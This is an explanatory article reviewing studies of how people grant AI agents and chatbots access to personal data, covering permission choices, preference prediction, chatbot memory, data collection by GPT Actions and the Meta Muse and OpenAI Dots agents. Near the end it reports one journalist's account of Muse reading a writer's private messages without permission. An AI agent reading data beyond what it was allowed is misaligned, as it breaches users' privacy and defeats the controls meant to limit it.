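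When an agent needed data to book a trip, participants chose "always share" for 43.9% of the data from a calendar but only 17.8% of the data from a cloud drive, which in these tasks held passport scans and visas. In 56.3% of cases, they shared the cloud-drive documents once and had the agent ask again next time.

The items people withheld most often included a child's name (withheld in 65.1% of requests), work information (57.4%) and passport information (54.0%). People withheld their social security number in about 46% of cases where the task needed it. When Gumusel and colleagues mentioned no task, about twice that percentage of people hesitated to share it.

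Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent could sometimes use a dummy value in place of a child's name or travel details. For the Lisbon trip, the agent could search for a hotel with a children's pool under any name, but the airline would need the child's passport name to issue the ticket. Using a placeholder until then would keep the real name from every site the agent only searched.

Participants were worse at refusing unnecessary data. Before some decisions, they picked out the data they thought the task needed. They shared unnecessary items about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the tool needed them, and still shared them 38% of the time when they correctly judged them unnecessary. These rates are probably higher than in real life because participants shared no real data, but they suggest that asking people about every item would not stop agents from collecting too much.

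### Predicting a person's answer

If people make consistent choices, software could learn to make some of them. Wu and colleagues built a program that combined a language model, given a participant's earlier choices, with a system that found other participants who had made similar choices. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Always guessing "share" would have been correct 69% of the time.

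Most of the improvement came from the person's own past choices. Given only someone's age, education, gender, use of AI and privacy concerns, the program predicted 66.9% of decisions correctly, which is worse than always predicting "share". After it was given the person's choices on one to four requests, its accuracy rose to 77.7%. It reached 94.4% only on the roughly a quarter of decisions where its confidence was highest.

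Even with 85% accuracy, the program would have shared 15.2% of the items that people had said never to share. The test also left out every "ask me next time" answer and 22 participants who had made few standing choices. In those cases, the right prediction would often be that the agent should ask.

Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, tested whether language models can predict a person's sharing choices without seeing any earlier ones. They used the answers of 1,000 people from five published studies, including those by Wu, Tran and Zufferey and their colleagues. They gave nine models facts about each person, such as their experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy, and asked the models to predict that person's answers to questions about sharing data. The most accurate, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time.

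That figure is not comparable with 85.1%, because most of these questions had four or five possible answers, and the others used a 100-point scale on which a prediction counted as right if it fell within 15 points. But the personal facts helped very little. On average, the models were right about 35% of the time with no information about the person and 39% when given the person's attitudes and experience. Predictions based on attitudes alone were often less accurate than those based on experience alone. Larger models were barely more accurate than smaller ones, and instructing two of the models to reason with the privacy calculus made no clear difference.

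The models were least accurate for people with a lot of experience of AI, who are presumably the most likely to use agents. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that models treat heavy use as a sign that someone shares freely, even though some heavy users are quite restrictive. So a privacy questionnaire at sign-up would be a poor basis for letting an agent decide what to share. The agent would do better to ask often at first and learn from the answers.

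### When an agent does the sharing

In the boundary study, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned participants to judge messages that a person would send or messages that an AI agent would send automatically for that person. Participants were less likely to accept messages that identified someone when an agent was the sender. Overall acceptance was about the same in both groups, and extra detail reduced it by about the same amount.

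The difference was largest when people shared facts about themselves. When an agent sent the message, their estimated odds of accepting a version that identified them were less than a third of their odds of accepting an anonymous one.

People receiving messages reacted similarly. When a sender shared personal facts about herself, recipients' acceptance of versions that named her was 28 to 30 percentage points lower if an agent had sent them. For named versions about a third person, the drop was 13 to 15 points. But recipients' acceptance of detailed, anonymous messages about a third person was 14 to 16 points higher when an agent sent them. The people the messages were about showed no reliable change, although they had the most to lose. These comparisons between roles were exploratory, so they need repeating.

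One explanation is that someone who writes her own message can reconsider until she sends it, while an agent might send her name to the wrong person before she notices. If so, people might worry less when an agent shows them each message before sending it. The study could not test this because its agents always sent messages automatically.

### What assistants should remember and forget

Memory is a separate question from sharing because a person may want a chatbot to know something today but not next month. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 chatbot users in China, most of them students, about ChatGPT's memory. They were generally happy for it to remember things that would help with later tasks, such as how they format code or the main points of a textbook. They did not want it to remember ID numbers,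 contact details, bank cards or unpublished research. One would not let it remember a permanent home address, and another would not let it remember political views. These preferences resemble the ones people have about what to type into a chatbot, except that unpublished research is sensitive because it is valuable.

Many interviewees misunderstood the memory feature. Some thought a chatbot remembered things only within a single conversation, so they could tell it something sensitive and assume closing the window would erase it. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data, which made memory seem more permanent than it is. One had turned memory on but never opened the page that lists what ChatGPT has saved.

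Interviewees wanted to approve memories before the chatbot saved them, set dates for deleting them and keep separate memories for different parts of their lives. Approving every memory would bring back the small decisions that memory is meant to remove. Setting expiry dates takes less attention and would help with the hospital appointment problem, because an approval that expires after the holiday can't cover what happens in March.

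In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 US users about times when they had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. They drew up 15 categories from the 179 incidents people described. Some, such as identifying information, health and finances, are familiar from surveys about sharing. Others rarely appear there, including negative feelings about oneself, tensions with friends or colleagues, and moments of loneliness or despair. Context also mattered within a category. For example, a user might be glad for a chatbot to remember that she works in tech but not that she is looking for another job.

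The researchers recruited only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so the study shows what people regret sharing with a chatbot but not how often they regret it. It also shows that people can't always withhold sensitive information. Some participants needed relationship or legal advice that depended on it, and others were distressed, drunk or short of sleep when they typed.

Existing controls don't suit these cases well. Users can turn memory off, but then they lose the useful parts too, or they can search saved memories and delete them one at a time. They can also use a temporary chat, but must choose it before they start typing. Xu and colleagues therefore built FENCE, which effectively lets a user set a standing refusal by choosing categories once. It then keeps any conversation that touches those categories out of memory. Fifteen people tried FENCE alongside ordinary memory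 controls in one-hour sessions and found it easier to use and more trustworthy.

FENCE can keep too much out of memory, the opposite fault of a standing permission. All 15 of its categories, including health, are on by default, and the software excludes the whole conversation. A diet app built this way would not save a user's nut allergy unless the user turned off the health category or made an exception for that chat. Even with FENCE, the company that runs the language model still receives each message in order to answer it.

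Some people like the idea of an agent cleaning up their old data. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) showed 116 US adults storyboards of nine imaginary AI privacy helpers. The three most popular all dealt with data that people had already shared, and did half or all of the work for them. One checked in with users from time to time and adjusted their old posts and settings to match their current wishes. It would need access to every account they wanted cleaned up, so the most popular privacy tools would also need some of the broadest standing permissions. Participants only ranked ideas and did not have to grant access to any accounts.

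### What add-ons request

The data that outside tools request through a chatbot differ from the data people guard most closely. The most detailed measurement, from May 2024, is in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2025), by Wu, Jaff and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the one behind the permission study. They collected about 119,500 GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT. Only 4.6% could send data to outside services, through connections called Actions. The researchers used a language model to classify the descriptions of what each Action collects, with about 92% accuracy. The table shows some results for the GPTs with Actions.

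| Data collected through Actions | Share of GPTs with Actions |
|---|---|
| Search query | 46.5% |
| Email address | 6.5% |
| Keys for other software services | 6.1% |
| Text messages | 4.1% |
| Name | 3.8% |
| GPS location | 2.3% |
| Exact address | 0.7% |
| Password | 0.7% |
| Phone number | 0.4% |

Phone numbers, which chatbot users firmly refuse to share, were hardly ever on the list. The most common item was the search query, meaning the user's request or something based on it, and a query can contain anything. A GPT called Healthy Chef had two Actions. One looked up recipes and received only the user's ingredients and dietary preferences. The other served advertising and received the user's whole message, including any health details. A user who mentioned her nut allergy to get a safe recipe would also have disclosed it to an advertising company, even if she had refused to give her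 phone number.

OpenAI prohibited GPTs from collecting passwords and similar credentials, but 9.1% of GPTs with Actions did so. Most of these collected keys or tokens for other software, and under 1% collected the password itself. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected, so even a user who read every privacy policy would usually not have learned everything that was collected.

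*On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2024) examined 786,036 apps in six stores and found 1,366 that collected sensitive personal information against their own privacy policies. That is fewer than one in 500, but the rate was probably much higher among the apps the researchers could properly check, because they could find descriptions of the data that outside services receive for only 5,498 apps.

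Many AI apps now connect to outside tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. *Ads for Agents* (2026) counted 98,542 online servers offering at least one tool through the protocol in November 2026, and nearly 1.2 million tools in total. The study was about advertising and tested only tools that did not involve private data, so its counts measure the size of the market but not how much personal information the tools request. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 77.2% of apps using the standard had some way to turn servers or tools on and off. With such a switch, the user again makes a single decision about everything a tool might later receive.

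### Muse, Dots and what adoption shows

Surveys suggest that people would be slow to give an AI agent such access. Most of Tran and colleagues' participants were unwilling to open their email to a chatbot, even when offered a premium subscription. Yet agents that need this access have spread quickly. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. On 21 October, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI first offered its agents, called Dots, to customers on its more expensive plans. On 2 December, it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

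Muse can send emails, book trips and make purchases, according to *Meta's new AI can read your emails, spend your money* (Lacsina, 2026). Dots can browse the web without being prompted, send email and buy things through the accounts the user connects. Choosing which accounts to connect is therefore the main way to limit what Dots can reach.

GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) describes three controls. Users choose what Muse may read in a connected account, whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models, and whether to approve an email or a purchase. The approval step lets users decide about each action, but not about what Muse reads to prepare it. For example, a user who approves an email to a hotel sees the email but not the messages Muse read to write it.

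These controls also work only if the agent follows them. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* is one journalist's account of an agent that did not. A single case can't show how common this is, but users would find it hard to notice. Global News' *Meta's AI agent Muse is stirring growing privacy fears. What to know* (2026) reports wider concern among experts about how Muse handles data.

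The 10 million accounts don't contradict the surveys, because they amount to roughly one in 30 adults in the two countries, and a minority that large could sign up even if most people refuse. Many of them may also have opened an account out of curiosity without connecting an inbox or anything else, since Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, found after a few days of testing that there was very little to learn before starting.

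People who connected their email may still object to some of what Muse reads there. The woman who connected her calendar would have excluded her therapy appointment if she could, but she would count as a willing user in any adoption figure. Others may have misunderstood what the agent keeps, or decided that Meta already knew it all. Meta could provide better evidence by publishing how many users connect each kind of account, how many narrow what Muse may read, and how many later disconnect.
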